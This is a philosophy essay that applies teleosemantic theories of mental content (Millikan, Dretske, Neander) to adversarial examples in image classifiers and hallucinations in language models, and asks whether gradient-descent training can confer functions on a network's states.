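# Adversarial examples and hallucinations as misrepresentation under teleosemantic theories

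## Teleosemantic theories and two kinds of network error

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how inner states come to represent things. A belief, a perception or a state of a frog's visual system has *content*, meaning that it represents the world as being a certain way and is correct if the world is that way. Teleosemantic theories derive content from functions, in the sense that the heart's function is to pump blood, and functions from a history of selection or learning. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske developed the main early versions in the 1980s, with animals and people in mind. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) applied these ideas to artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, which learn a task from examples.

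Neural networks fail in two ways that can be compared with human mistakes. An image classifier, which assigns labels to pictures, may change its answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Engineers call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. A language model, which produces text, may state something false as if it were true, which is called a *hallucination*. A state can be in error only if it has content that the facts fail to match, so whether these failures are errors depends on what the network's inner states represent, if they represent anything.

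### The problem of error

Suppose someone sees a crumpled sheet of paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, which follows the custom of writing the names of inner states in capitals. The target of the person's CAT state is the paper, but its content is *cat*. These do not match, so the state misrepresents the paper.

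Any theory of content has to allow for such mistakes, and the simplest one does not. On what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Cats cause CAT, so CAT represents cats. But on this occasion crumpled paper caused CAT, so CAT represents crumpled paper too. Its content is then *cat or crumpled paper*, which correctly describes the sheet in the street, so the person has made no mistake. The same reasoning rules out every other mistake, because anything that triggers a state becomes part of what it represents. This is called the *disjunction problem*, after the "or" in the unwanted content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its best-known form to a paper Fodor published in 1984, and gives a starker example in which a blow to the head can also cause DOG, so the content of DOG becomes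 *dog or blow to the head*.

Appealing to reliable signs instead of causes does not help. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, recall Paul Grice's remark that spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. A doctor, however, can believe that the patient has measles and be wrong. Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, concluded that a theory that describes only how thinkers relate to the world when they represent it truly cannot distinguish two kinds of failure, "those that are not true and those that are not representations".

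Counting only the causes at work in good conditions, such as decent light and an attentive observer, is difficult because those conditions have to be identified without relying on the content of CAT. Defining them as the conditions in which only cats cause CAT would presuppose the content the theory was supposed to explain.

Roche and Sober distinguish the disjunction problem from the related *distality problem*. When someone sees a cat, the cat reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the retina sends signals to the brain. Each of these steps helps to cause the representation CAT, even when the representation is correct. The distality problem is to explain why CAT has *distal* content, about the animal across the street, rather than *proximal* content, about the pattern on the retina. For an image classifier, the corresponding choice is between content about a dog and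 content about an array of pixel values, and altering a picture changes only the pixel values.

### Functions that come from selection

Teleosemanticists reply by asking what the state, or the mechanism behind it, is for. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is a function. On the *selected-effects* account, often called etiological, an item's *proper function* is the effect that led selection to favour items of its type. Hearts spread because pumping helped ancestral animals survive, while the thumping was a by-product that contributed nothing.

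Larry Wright gave an early version in the 1970s, on which the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. This is too loose because it implies that when a man grips a live pole and the current running through him stops him from letting go, his grip has the function of letting the current through. Later authors therefore added selection to the definition. In 1991, Karen Neander defined the function of a bodily part as the effect by which parts of its type contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the underlying genes.

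Because the function comes from the history of the type, a particular item can have it and fail to perform it. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Teleosemantic theories explain falsehood using this difference between what a thing does and what it is supposed to do, which the crude causal theory lacked. "Supposed to" has no moral force here, and defenders of these theories treat functional norms as plain facts about what happened. A false perception is still a different failure from a faulty gland, since a mechanism in perfect order can produce a false state in unlucky surroundings.

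Something can have a function that it rarely performs. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though nearly all sperm die without doing so.

Natural selection is only one source of functions. Papineau has appealed to learning, Dretske to conditioning and Millikan to the selection of cultural items. Justin Garson has proposed that differential retention, in which some things are kept and others dropped, may count as selection even if nothing reproduces. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's view that learning and design can also give functions to a system's states. A teleosemantic theory needs some such extension to apply to neural networks, which have no biological ancestors and would otherwise have no functions.

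### Dretske, Millikan and Neander

Dretske started from indication. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring doorbells. If people begin to make the buttons out of nuts and squirrels press them, the ringing no longer indicates a visitor. More exactly, R indicates C when, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is one. Indication in this sense cannot be false, but a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to do it. Hence Dretske's theory: *a state R represents C if and only if R has the function of indicating C.*

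Dretske himself raised a difficulty for this theory, using the example of marine bacteria. Some of these bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so downwards, into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby will lead them upwards to their death. The bacteria have then misrepresented their surroundings if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field, and the same history seems to support both descriptions. In 1986 Dretske proposed that determinate content requires learning. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same distal thing, there is no closed list of proximal stimuli that its internal state could have the function of indicating instead. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, which closes the list.

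Millikan explains what a representation means by how it is used. She distinguishes its *producer*, the mechanism that makes it, from its *consumer*, the mechanism that uses it. Papineau illustrates the distinction with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that hear the eagle call and look up are the consumers. Looking up helps them only if an eagle is coming, so the call means *eagle*, even if callers also regularly give it for low aeroplanes and fast-moving clouds. Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and its motor control.

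For Millikan, the content of a representation is, in general, the condition it had to correspond to in the past for its consumer to perform the function for which selection kept consumers of that type. She calls such conditions Normal, capitalized, because they explain past successes and need not be frequent. The theory also covers states that have never occurred before. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) explains that an item can derive a function from the device that produces it. For example, a skin pattern that no octopus has shown before still has the function of hiding the animal where it is.

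Neander returns to the system that produces the representation: *a sensory or perceptual state R represents C if the system that produces R has the function of producing R in response to C.* The response is causal, and the theory doesn't require that R and C always occurred together during selection. *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, Mendelovici and Bourget's review of her 2017 book, describes two additions. First, if several links in a causal chain meet the condition, the state represents the most distant one. Second, some systems have the function of producing analogs, inner states whose similarities to one another mirror the similarities among outer things, so a state can represent a value that never occurred during selection. Neander offers this account only for perception, which makes it easier to apply to an image classifier than to a language model.

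The usual test case for these theories is the frog, which snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Millikan holds that the state behind the snap represents frog food, because snapping fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed. Neander holds that it represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's visual system does not respond to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. If a frog snaps at a passing inedible pellet, its state is false on Millikan's theory but true on Neander's. Neander's theory still allows for error. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a relay station in the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or at its own limbs, and then its state is false on her theory too. Dretske's formula by itself seems not to settle what the frog's state represents, for the same reason as with the bacteria.

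Paul Pietroski invented the kimu to make Millikan's theory look strange. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation only for that reason. On Neander's theory the brain state represents red, but on Millikan's it represents the absence of snorf, even though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would eagerly approach a group of snorf with a red flag in the middle.

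Millikan accepts the consequence. She replies that the properties a state represents need not be the ones that cause it. Otherwise, she argues, no tortoise could think of anything as food, because being nutritious is invisible. Neander answers that the sciences of perception explain what an animal sees in terms of visible features, and that a theory of perceptual content should fit those explanations. The dispute arises for any detector that responds to one feature but exists because of another feature that usually accompanies the first.

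It might seem that selection would at least prefer states that are never false, which would favour undemanding contents. Roche and Sober show that it need not. They compare a frog that only ever believes "fly or pellet", and so is never wrong, with one that tries to tell flies from pellets and sometimes fails. The frog that is never wrong swallows every pellet. The other does better whenever

c · s₂ · (1 − e₂) > b · s₁ · e₁,

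where c is the cost of eating a pellet, b the benefit of eating a fly, s₂ and s₁ the probabilities of meeting a pellet or a fly, and e₂ and e₁ the probabilities of mistaking the one for the other. If pellets are five times as common as flies and forty times as costly as a fly is beneficial, the frog that takes risks comes out ahead even if it is wrong 99 times in 100. So a high rate of error is no proof that a theorist has assigned the wrong content.

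### How the networks learn

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*, written together as θ. For an image classifier, the input, x, is a list of numbers that give the brightness and colour of every pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple step (such as turning negative sums into zero) and passes the results on. The last layer produces a score for each label, and the program converts the scores into probabilities, which engineers call the network's confidence. The weights start out random, so the network's answers are useless at first.

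Training changes the weights. Engineers begin with a large collection of pictures to which people have attached labels. They run a picture through the network and compute the *loss*, J(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to y. This comes to about 0.1 if the probability was 90 percent and about 4.6 if it was 1 percent. Calculus then supplies the *gradient*, which lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. *Gradient descent* moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

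θ ← θ − η ∇J(θ, x, y).

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and η sets the step size. In practice, the program averages over a batch of pictures at each step and takes many steps.

The engineers do not write a description of a panda into the program. According to Landau and Keren, training may instead produce early layers that function as edge detectors and later layers that are sensitive to parts of objects. After training, the engineers fix the weights and test the network on pictures they had set aside. They assume that the training and test pictures come from a single probability distribution over pictures and labels, called the *training distribution*.

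A language model first learns from text by the same method, in a stage called *pre-training*. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The input is a run of tokens, the output is a probability for every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. That token serves as the label, so nobody has to mark sentences as true or false. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the model further and reward answers that people judge good or that pass automatic checks.

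Gradient descent resembles selection up to a point. The weights have their present values because earlier adjustments lowered the loss, much as hearts exist because pumping kept animals alive. But ordinary training repeatedly revises a single network instead of selecting among rival networks that leave descendants, so a defender of network functions would have to rely on something like Garson's looser notion or Shea's appeal to learning. Millikan's theory also requires a consumer. In a classifier, the consumers might be the later layers, which use what the early layers produce, or the people who read the label. The same two options exist for a language model.

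### A panda and a date of birth

The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled it "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern computed from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The pattern changed each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person sees the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence.

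Goodfellow and colleagues call such results misclassifications, and by ImageNet's labels they are. But a wrong label does not show that any state inside GoogLeNet was false. The network may have represented a panda as a gibbon, or it may have correctly registered a pattern in the pixels that people cannot see.

As an example of a hallucination, suppose a user asks a language model when a minor nineteenth-century botanist was born, and the date appears nowhere in the training text. The model outputs "14 March 1832", which is wrong. The date is a possible one, and the answer is worded just like one the model could have reproduced from its training text. The program ran exactly as it does when it gives correct dates. The output is an unremarkable guess at how such a text might continue, but it is a false answer to the user's question.

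A teleosemantic account of the two cases has three questions to answer:

1. Which conditions count as normal for a network whose training used a fixed body of data?
2. Is the response to an adversarial example an error, or the correct detection of a feature that people do not notice?
3. Is a hallucination a failure of function, and if it is, which function has gone unperformed?

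## Malfunction, abnormal conditions and misrepresentation

Malfunction concerns the state of a mechanism, abnormal conditions concern the state of its surroundings, and misrepresentation concerns the truth of what it represents. Defining error as malfunction under abnormal conditions conflates the three. This mistake is easy to make because teleosemantic theories explain error through functions, which an item can fail to perform, and also appeal to normal conditions. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, reports the common assumption that misperception and false belief are possible because malfunction is possible.

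Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, uses falls on a staircase to distinguish malfunction from misrepresentation. Suppose an optical illusion makes someone see ten steps where there are twelve, and she falls. Her eyes and brain are working properly, but she has misrepresented the stairs. If she sees all twelve steps but falls because of arthritis, her body has malfunctioned and her perception is accurate. If a neural accident gives her double vision and that makes her fall, a malfunction has caused the misrepresentation.

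Things without content can also fail to perform their functions without malfunctioning. A healthy heart may not pump enough blood under extreme pressure, but nobody would call it diseased for that reason. An item malfunctions only if a fault in the item leaves it unable to perform its function, like the can opener in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that will not open a can however hard one forces it. *How to Explain Miscomputation* defines miscomputation as a special kind of malfunction, in which a system computes in a way that it should not. The illusion on the stairs rules out defining misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction.

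### The frog and the pellet

Frogs snap at lead pellets as readily as at flies if an experimenter flicks the pellets past them at the right speed and distance. Allen points out in *A Tale of Two Froggies* that a frog could swallow enough pellets to sink.

When a dark lead pellet crosses a frog's field of view, the retina responds to a small moving shape, and the visual system sends the same signal it sends for flies. The prey-catching system shoots out the tongue, which lands on the pellet, and the frog swallows it. No part of the frog is defective, and each part has done what it did in ancestral frogs when they caught a meal. But the function of the prey-catching system is to feed the frog, and the frog has had no food, because the tongue landed on lead where ancestral frogs' tongues landed on food. On Millikan's account, the signal represents that there is frog food at that place and time,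 so it is false.

If the signal's content were *food or pellet*, the frog would have made no mistake. Allen's case of two imaginary frogs counts against this reading. One frog lived before anyone made lead pellets, and the other is a descendant with the same visual system, the first of its line to meet a pellet. Selection has had no time to respond to pellets, so a theory that bases content on history has to give the two frogs' signals the same content. Pellets did not exist in the early frog's time, so they were not part of its signal's content, and they are not part of the descendant's either. A deeper problem remains, because early frogs surely snapped at some inedible things too, and the signal might therefore represent whatever triggers it, edible or not. Allen thinks that selection does bear on the choice between this content and *food*, because frogs benefited from swallowing the edible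 things.

It is hard to save the slogan by saying that the signal malfunctioned even if the eye did not, because the signal itself has no fault. *In Defense of Proper Functions* contains something close to this proposal. A device that works under conditions not normal for it may produce things that cannot perform their own functions, and the frog's signal cannot guide the tongue to food. But the same neurons firing in the same way would have made a true signal if a fly had been there. The signal fails only because of what it happens to meet, unlike a can opener with a broken blade, which fails on every can.

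### Normal conditions in Millikan's sense

Millikan's capitalised "Normal" is easiest to understand through the example of the hoverfly. *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan, 1990) takes the example from the biologists Collett and Land. Male hoverflies hover in one spot for much of the day, ready to dart after passing females. They react so readily that they mostly chase pebbles, distant birds and tiny midges, and only very occasionally a female.

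A male does not fly towards his target. He turns and accelerates along a straight line that will intercept it. Females are all about the same size, so they come into view at about the same distance, 0.7 metres, and they cruise at about 8 metres per second. Males accelerate at 30 to 35 metres per second squared. Geometry then fixes the turn:

turn = α − ω/10 ± 180°.

Here α is the angle of the target's image from the centre of the male's retina, and ω is the speed of the image across the retina in degrees per second. If α is 60° and ω is 100° per second, he has to turn 130°. Collett and Land found that males apply this rule to dried peas and flying blocks of wood just as they do to females.

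Almost everything a male hoverfly does fits the rule "dart after anything that covers about half a degree of the retina". Millikan denies that following this rule is the mechanism's purpose. Only the chases that ended at a female produced descendants, so only those chases explain why males still have the mechanism. A Normal explanation of how an item performs its function is the one that fits most of its ancestors' successes, and the Normal conditions are those the explanation has to mention. For the hoverfly, they include a female of the usual size flying at the usual speed, a condition that does not hold on most flights. The explanation only has to be typical of the successes, which may be a tiny share of the attempts.

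This also explains how sperm can have a function that nearly all of them fail to perform. Only the sperm that reached an egg left descendants, and the tail spread because it helped them get there.

If the most frequent conditions fixed content instead, the male's signal would represent small passing objects in general, since those are its usual triggers. Chasing a pebble would then be correct. Each common cause of error would become part of the content, and the disjunction problem would return.

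Millikan also uses Normal explanations to separate success from luck. Suppose the wind turns a male until he faces the right way. His movement fits the rule, but his nerves and muscles did not produce it in the way that explains his ancestors' successes, so Millikan counts it as an accident. A blind or crippled male cannot follow the rule, but following it is still one of his biological purposes. A healthy male that chases a bird follows the rule about his retina perfectly but fails to do what the rule is for. Following the rule depends mostly on the male's own health, while catching females also depends on the wind, the females' size and speed, and perhaps their willingness.

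### Content and background conditions

Ancestral frogs could not have caught flies without gravity or oxygen, so a full explanation of their past successes includes these conditions as well as the presence of food. If content included every such condition, the frog's signal would represent that there is food, that the oxygen concentration is above 18 percent and that gravity has its usual strength. A teleosemantic theory therefore has to distinguish the condition that fixes the signal's content from the background conditions.

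According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several interpreters of Millikan propose that only conditions specific to a representation count towards its content. Frogs need oxygen and gravity whether or not they are signalling, so neither is part of the content. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* expresses the idea by identifying content with the states of affairs that Normally vary with the representations. For example, beavers slap the water with their tails to warn other beavers, and the time and place of a slap correspond to the time and place of danger. Gravity does not change from one slap to the next, so it is not part of the content.

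Robert Cummins, in chapters that begin with *Covariance II*, draws the line between "basic factors" and boundary conditions. Honey bees dance to direct other bees to flowers, and a flight succeeds only if there are flowers in the indicated direction and no clouds of insecticide on the way. Both conditions are necessary. Cummins argues that only the flowers are basic, because plenty of flights must have met no insecticide and found no flowers, and those flights did nothing to preserve the mechanism that responds to dances. He compares the formula for the period of a simple pendulum,

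T = 2π√(l/g),

where l is its length and g the strength of gravity. The formula ignores friction and air resistance, and a physicist can add their effects afterwards. But nobody could start from friction and add length afterwards, since there is no such thing as the way a pendulum would swing if length were not a factor.

The comparison is helpful, but the argument about flights seems insufficient. A flight that found flowers but ended in insecticide did nothing to preserve the mechanism either. The flowers are presumably different because their presence usually determined whether a flight succeeded, while hardly any flights encountered insecticide.

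Circumstances that change from one snap to the next are harder to dismiss than gravity. A fly may carry an infection, or a crow may be standing beside the frog, and then snapping brings disease or death. In her 1995 paper "Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning", Karen Neander argued that Millikan's theory therefore gives the frog's signal an absurdly detailed content, such as *food that is not infected, when no crow is standing by*. Millikan replies that the signal could have that content only if the visual system, which produces the signal, had the function of making signals that match so specific a condition. For this, the visual system would have to be sensitive to something at the eye that carries information about infections and crows, and Millikan holds that nothing at the eye carries such information.

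The philosopher Manolo Martínez has disputed this reply, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether it departs from Millikan's original theory. The reply also comes close to Neander's position. A frog's eye is not sensitive to nutrition as such, so Millikan has to hold that a small moving shape carries information about food, while nothing at the eye carries information about infection in the same way. That is plausible for most ponds, but it makes content depend on what the producer can detect as well as what the consumer needs.

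Biologists who study animal signals draw a similar distinction in practice. Allen notes that vervet monkeys and chickens give alarm calls for birds of prey only when companions who could benefit are near. An audience is a normal condition both for making the call and for the call to do any good. Yet ethologists translate the call as "avian predator present", without adding "and a companion present".

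### Eight combinations

Three questions can now replace the slogan: is the mechanism that produces the representation intact, are its surroundings Normal, and is the content true? The second question has to be about the producer's surroundings, because the truth of the signal is itself a Normal condition for the consumer. Normal surroundings for the frog's visual system include enough light and small dark moving things that are food. For an instrument, they are the surroundings its designers relied on. The table uses the contents that Millikan's theory assigns to the animals' representations.

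| Mechanism | Surroundings | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Normal | True | A healthy frog snaps at a fly. |
| Intact | Normal | False | None, on Millikan's definition of "Normal". |
| Intact | Not Normal | True | A healthy beaver slaps the water at a drifting log while an unseen wolf comes down the bank. |
| Intact | Not Normal | False | A healthy frog snaps at a pellet. A sound fuel gauge reads "full" because the tank is full of water. |
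| Broken | Normal | True | A gauge has jammed at "full", and the driver has just filled the tank with fuel. |
| Broken | Normal | False | A frog with a damaged thalamus, in good light, snaps at its own leg. |
| Broken | Not Normal | True | A compass needle has reversed its magnetism, and a nearby magnet swings it round to point north. |
| Broken | Not Normal | False | The jammed gauge reads "full" when the tank is half full of water. |

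Cummins illustrates Dretske's theory with a fuel gauge in a tank filled with water. The gauge still has the function of indicating fuel, so it misrepresents the water as fuel even though it is not broken.

Only the jammed gauge in the watery tank fits the slogan. The frog with the pellet is not malfunctioning, and the frog with the damaged thalamus is in normal surroundings. The compass is faulty and in abnormal surroundings, but it points in the right direction.

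The jammed gauge on a full tank and the beaver that slaps at a log are right by luck. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, argue that a theory of content should explain accidental correctness as well as error. On Millikan's theory, a signal is true if the state of affairs it is supposed to correspond to obtains, whatever caused the signal. If a frog's nerve fires by accident just as a fly goes past, the signal is true and the frog eats, but the explanation of its meal differs from that of its ancestors' meals.

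Millikan's definitions leave one row without an example. The producer's function is to make signals that match the world, so an intact producer in fully Normal surroundings makes a true signal. If "Normal" meant "usual", a healthy hoverfly chasing a pebble in everyday surroundings would fill the row.

An investigator can find out which surroundings are Normal by explaining how ancestral frogs got fed, without first deciding which of their signals were true. This answers the objection that a defender can respond to any error in an intact animal by declaring the surroundings abnormal. That objection would hold, and the theory would be empty, if "Normal" meant "such as to make the signal true". A difficulty remains because the explanation involves several factors, and whether the frog misrepresents the pellet depends on which of them is used.

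### Neander on which frogs are wrong

"Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning" discusses this difficulty. Neander's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is an antelope gene that alters the shape of the animal's haemoglobin, which increases its uptake of oxygen. The antelope can then climb to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. Better food makes it healthier, more vigorous in escaping predators and more attractive to mates, and so more likely to survive and reproduce. Every step from the extra oxygen onwards helped the gene spread. None of these steps is a side effect like the thump of the heart, so distinguishing functions from side effects does not single out one step as the function.

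The frog's visual system similarly responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, get nutrients, and so survive and breed. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet represents it correctly if the system's function is to respond to such things, but misrepresents it if the function is to find food. Neander's problem differs from Fodor's worry that flies and small, dark, moving things always occurred together in the frog's habitat, because her problem would remain even if many of those things had been inedible.

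The 1995 paper introduced a trait's *most specific function*, which is roughly what the part itself contributes, as opposed to later results that depend on other parts and on the world. Everyday judgements of malfunction seem to fit this idea. If an antelope starves because fire has destroyed the high pasture, nobody would say that its haemoglobin is defective. The frog's visual system contributes a response to a moving shape, so Neander holds that its state represents the shape.

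On Neander's theory, a frog can be mistaken even if its state does not represent flies or food. Many early writers thought this was impossible, and so assumed that the state had to represent one or the other. Her theory counts the frog with the damaged thalamus as mistaken, along with any frog whose state occurs in response to something large and looming. It also allows for error without damage. Colour blindness makes people see colours wrongly, but contrast illusions and odd viewing conditions can do so even when the eye is healthy. Neander and Millikan therefore agree that misrepresentation can occur without malfunction, but they disagree about whether the frog with the pellet is an example.

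Other theorists also disagree about whether the frog misrepresents the pellet when it snaps at it. Nicholas Agar proposes the content *small, dark, moving food*, which makes the snap an error. Papineau holds that content is indeterminate in creatures that lack beliefs and desires, so there may be no fact about whether the frog is in error.

Identifying the consumer of the frog's signal does not by itself settle what the signal represents. One consumer is the system that turns the frog towards its target, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this system's function could be to turn the frog towards food or towards small, dark, moving things. Millikan therefore has to rely mainly on Normal conditions to settle the content. A feeling that the frog is obviously wrong is a weak basis for choosing between the theories, and Allen doubts that frogs are a good test case, because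 no scientific controversy depends on how to translate their neural signals.

### Dretske's channel conditions

In Dretske's theory, the suitable conditions are *channel conditions*, the background conditions in his definition of indication. For the doorbell, they would include intact wiring and no squirrels around to press the button. Indication cannot be false while the channel conditions hold, so false states must occur either when those conditions have lapsed or after the state has acquired its function.

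In 1981 Dretske located the good conditions in a learning period, when a state occurs only when C is the case. The creature comes to rely on the state and continues to do so after other things begin to trigger it. Cummins objects that innate representations have no learning period, and that animals and people seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. He also argues that if a shrew can trigger the state MOUSE after the learning period, it could have done so during that period, in which case the state was never a perfect indicator of mice.

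The later version, on which a state represents what it has the function of indicating, has part of the same problem. Selection can favour a mechanism for indicating C only if the mechanism did indicate C, and on the strict definition of indication this means it gave no false alarms during selection. Fodor doubted that real creatures meet this requirement often enough. Hoverflies do not, since males have presumably always chased pebbles. A defender could add "no pebbles about" to the channel conditions, but the only reason for choosing that condition is that a response to a pebble would be wrong, and the theory was supposed to explain why it is wrong. Requiring an undistracted perceiver has a similar fault, because distraction is itself a mental notion.

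Millikan's requirement is much weaker. The state must have matched the world often enough for its consumers to benefit, and the match must explain how they benefited. The hoverfly's signal could meet this requirement even if the probability of a female, given the signal, were only one in a hundred. Dretske sometimes wrote as if indication came in degrees, which would bring him closer to Millikan, but he did not develop the idea, and his 1981 book contains several arguments against it.

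### Functioning properly and getting things right

In a 1998 essay, John Haugeland argued that no biological theory can explain truth, because functioning properly and getting things right are judged by different norms. He imagined a species of bird that eats insects in a place where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are not. The birds have evolved a mechanism that detects yellow and stops them from attacking. Haugeland held that if a healthy bird turns away from one of the rare harmless yellow butterflies, there are no grounds for saying that the bird mistook it for a poisonous one. In his view, the response can mean only what actually produces it in normal birds under normal conditions.

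Mann and Pain discuss a further part of the example, in which the mechanism also responds to a certain pattern of red and green stripes because of a limitation in its construction. Butterflies with that pattern are generally edible, but every bird of the species avoids them. An individual bird can malfunction compared with the rest of the flock, but Haugeland saw no sense in which the whole species could be wrong, generation after generation. A biologist could say at most that the birds' powers of discrimination are limited.

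The case of the harmless yellow butterfly seems to fail as an objection to Millikan's theory. It assumes that a response means whatever usually produces it, which Millikan denies. Avoiding butterflies helped ancestral birds when the butterflies were poisonous, so on her theory the state represents poison and the healthy bird is in error, like the frog with the pellet. Toribio reaches the same conclusion on the grounds that the birds use yellow as a sign of poison. If a bird goes hungry because it refused a harmless butterfly, something has gone wrong even though the bird is not malfunctioning.

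The striped butterflies are a stronger challenge, because the whole species makes the error. Millikan had already described a comparable case in her paper on hoverflies. Suppose every male hoverfly's nervous system is built in a way that blinds him to targets whose images cross his retina clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second. The behaviour of all normal males then fits the rule "turn according to the formula, except in that range, where you stay put". Millikan denies that they have the purpose of following this rule, since staying put never helped an ancestor to mate, and so a whole species can fall short of its own biological norm.

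The same reasoning applies to the birds. Avoiding striped butterflies never benefited any bird, so if the state represents poison, it is false of those butterflies. It also seems to be false of them on Neander's theory, because selection favoured the mechanism for responding to yellow, and the response to stripes was a by-product. The birds' mistake would be a *reliable misrepresentation*, which *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality* (Mendelovici and Bourget, 2020) defines as getting things wrong in the same way all the time.

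A critic can still ask why we should call the signal false rather than just unsuccessful. Mann and Pain answer that truth and falsity explain the success and failure of the system that receives the signal. The frog that snaps at a shadow goes hungry because its signal did not match the world. Falsity is different from failure, since a frog may also go hungry when its signal is true, if its tongue is injured and misses the fly. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept much of this account but deny that the frog's signal has truth conditions. Part of their disagreement with Millikan may be about words, as Mann and Pain suspect, but Hutto and Myin also require that a true or false state represent its object under one description and not another.

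Haugeland's own account of truth requires a commitment that no frog or bird has. He thought that to represent an object, a creature must be committed to the object's behaving consistently, and that it shows this commitment by being ready to check one test against another. A person can examine a butterfly's colour by eye, with a colorimeter or by chemical analysis, and will suspect a mistake if the results disagree. Mann and Pain reply that such commitments might themselves rest on proper functions, acquired through learning or cultural selection, and that Haugeland gives no argument against this. Their reply shows that his account and teleosemantics may be compatible, but it does not supply the missing explanation.

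Toribio concedes more to Haugeland. She calls the bird's error *mindless misrepresentation* and distinguishes it from *cognitive error*, for which we can hold the thinker responsible. Her example is Joe, a trained logician who knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learnt from a reliable source that Paris is larger than St. Louis. He then asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. His assertion would be false even if none of his actions ever depended on the size of St. Louis. Unlike the bird, Joe had everything he needed to get it right, so we can ask him for his reasons and tell him that he should have done better. Toribio thinks that teleological theories can explain the bird's mistake but have not explained Joe's.

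## What counts as normal conditions for a trained network

A frog's Normal conditions are the conditions that explain how its ancestors succeeded in catching prey. A trained network also has a history of successes, but they all occurred inside a computer, on a fixed set of images. That history can determine the network's Normal conditions only if training resembles selection closely enough to produce functions.

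### Training as selection

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take the function of a configuration of weights to be its role in reducing the loss, because configurations that reduce error tend to persist, just as traits that improve fitness do. The crucial difference, in their view, is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights in the direction of lower loss. They think this does not matter to teleosemantics, because both processes have an aim and can proceed toward it in a normal or an abnormal way.

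They seem right about mutation. Even if mutations had favoured better hearts from the start, hearts would still have spread because they pumped blood. But they do not explain which way of pursuing low loss counts as normal, and the analogy has other weak points.

Gradient descent revises a single network, so there are no rival variants to select among, as there are in natural selection. A new weight value has also had no effects yet when it is set. The value's survival through thousands of later steps is a closer parallel to selection. It survives because changing it would have raised the loss.

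On Justin Garson's account of differential retention, a trait has the function of doing whatever made it reproduce more, or last longer, than its rivals in the same population. Neurons do not reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do, so they can have functions too. Garson uses this to explain how new functions arise in a brain. Similarly, if an infant learns that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a soft one, the habit of crying piercingly acquires a function.

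Critics object that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, though nobody thinks hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson first replied that the rocks are not a population, because the erosion of one doesn't affect the others. The critics then described rocks that smash into one another as they roll down a mountain, and Garson now accepts that the theory needs a substantive revision.

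The weights of a single network fit this theory badly because none of them outlasts another. They do affect one another, but all are present throughout training and only their values change. Whole networks fit better, because engineers often train several from different random starting points, test them on pictures they have set aside, and keep the best. Each network's chance of being kept then depends on the others. The set-aside pictures never change a weight, but they are part of the history that explains why the chosen network is in use. People can do the choosing, since Garson allows selection to involve minds as long as the resulting function depends on what happened and not on anyone's present wishes.

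Brandon Conley has suggested a way to do without differential retention. On Millikan's theory, a device can pass on functions to the things it produces. A synapse could therefore get its function from the pruning mechanism that shaped it, and the mechanism could get its own from natural selection. For a network, the training program would take the place of the pruning mechanism. The program's function presumably comes from the engineers who wrote and copied it, so the network's functions would still depend on people's purposes.

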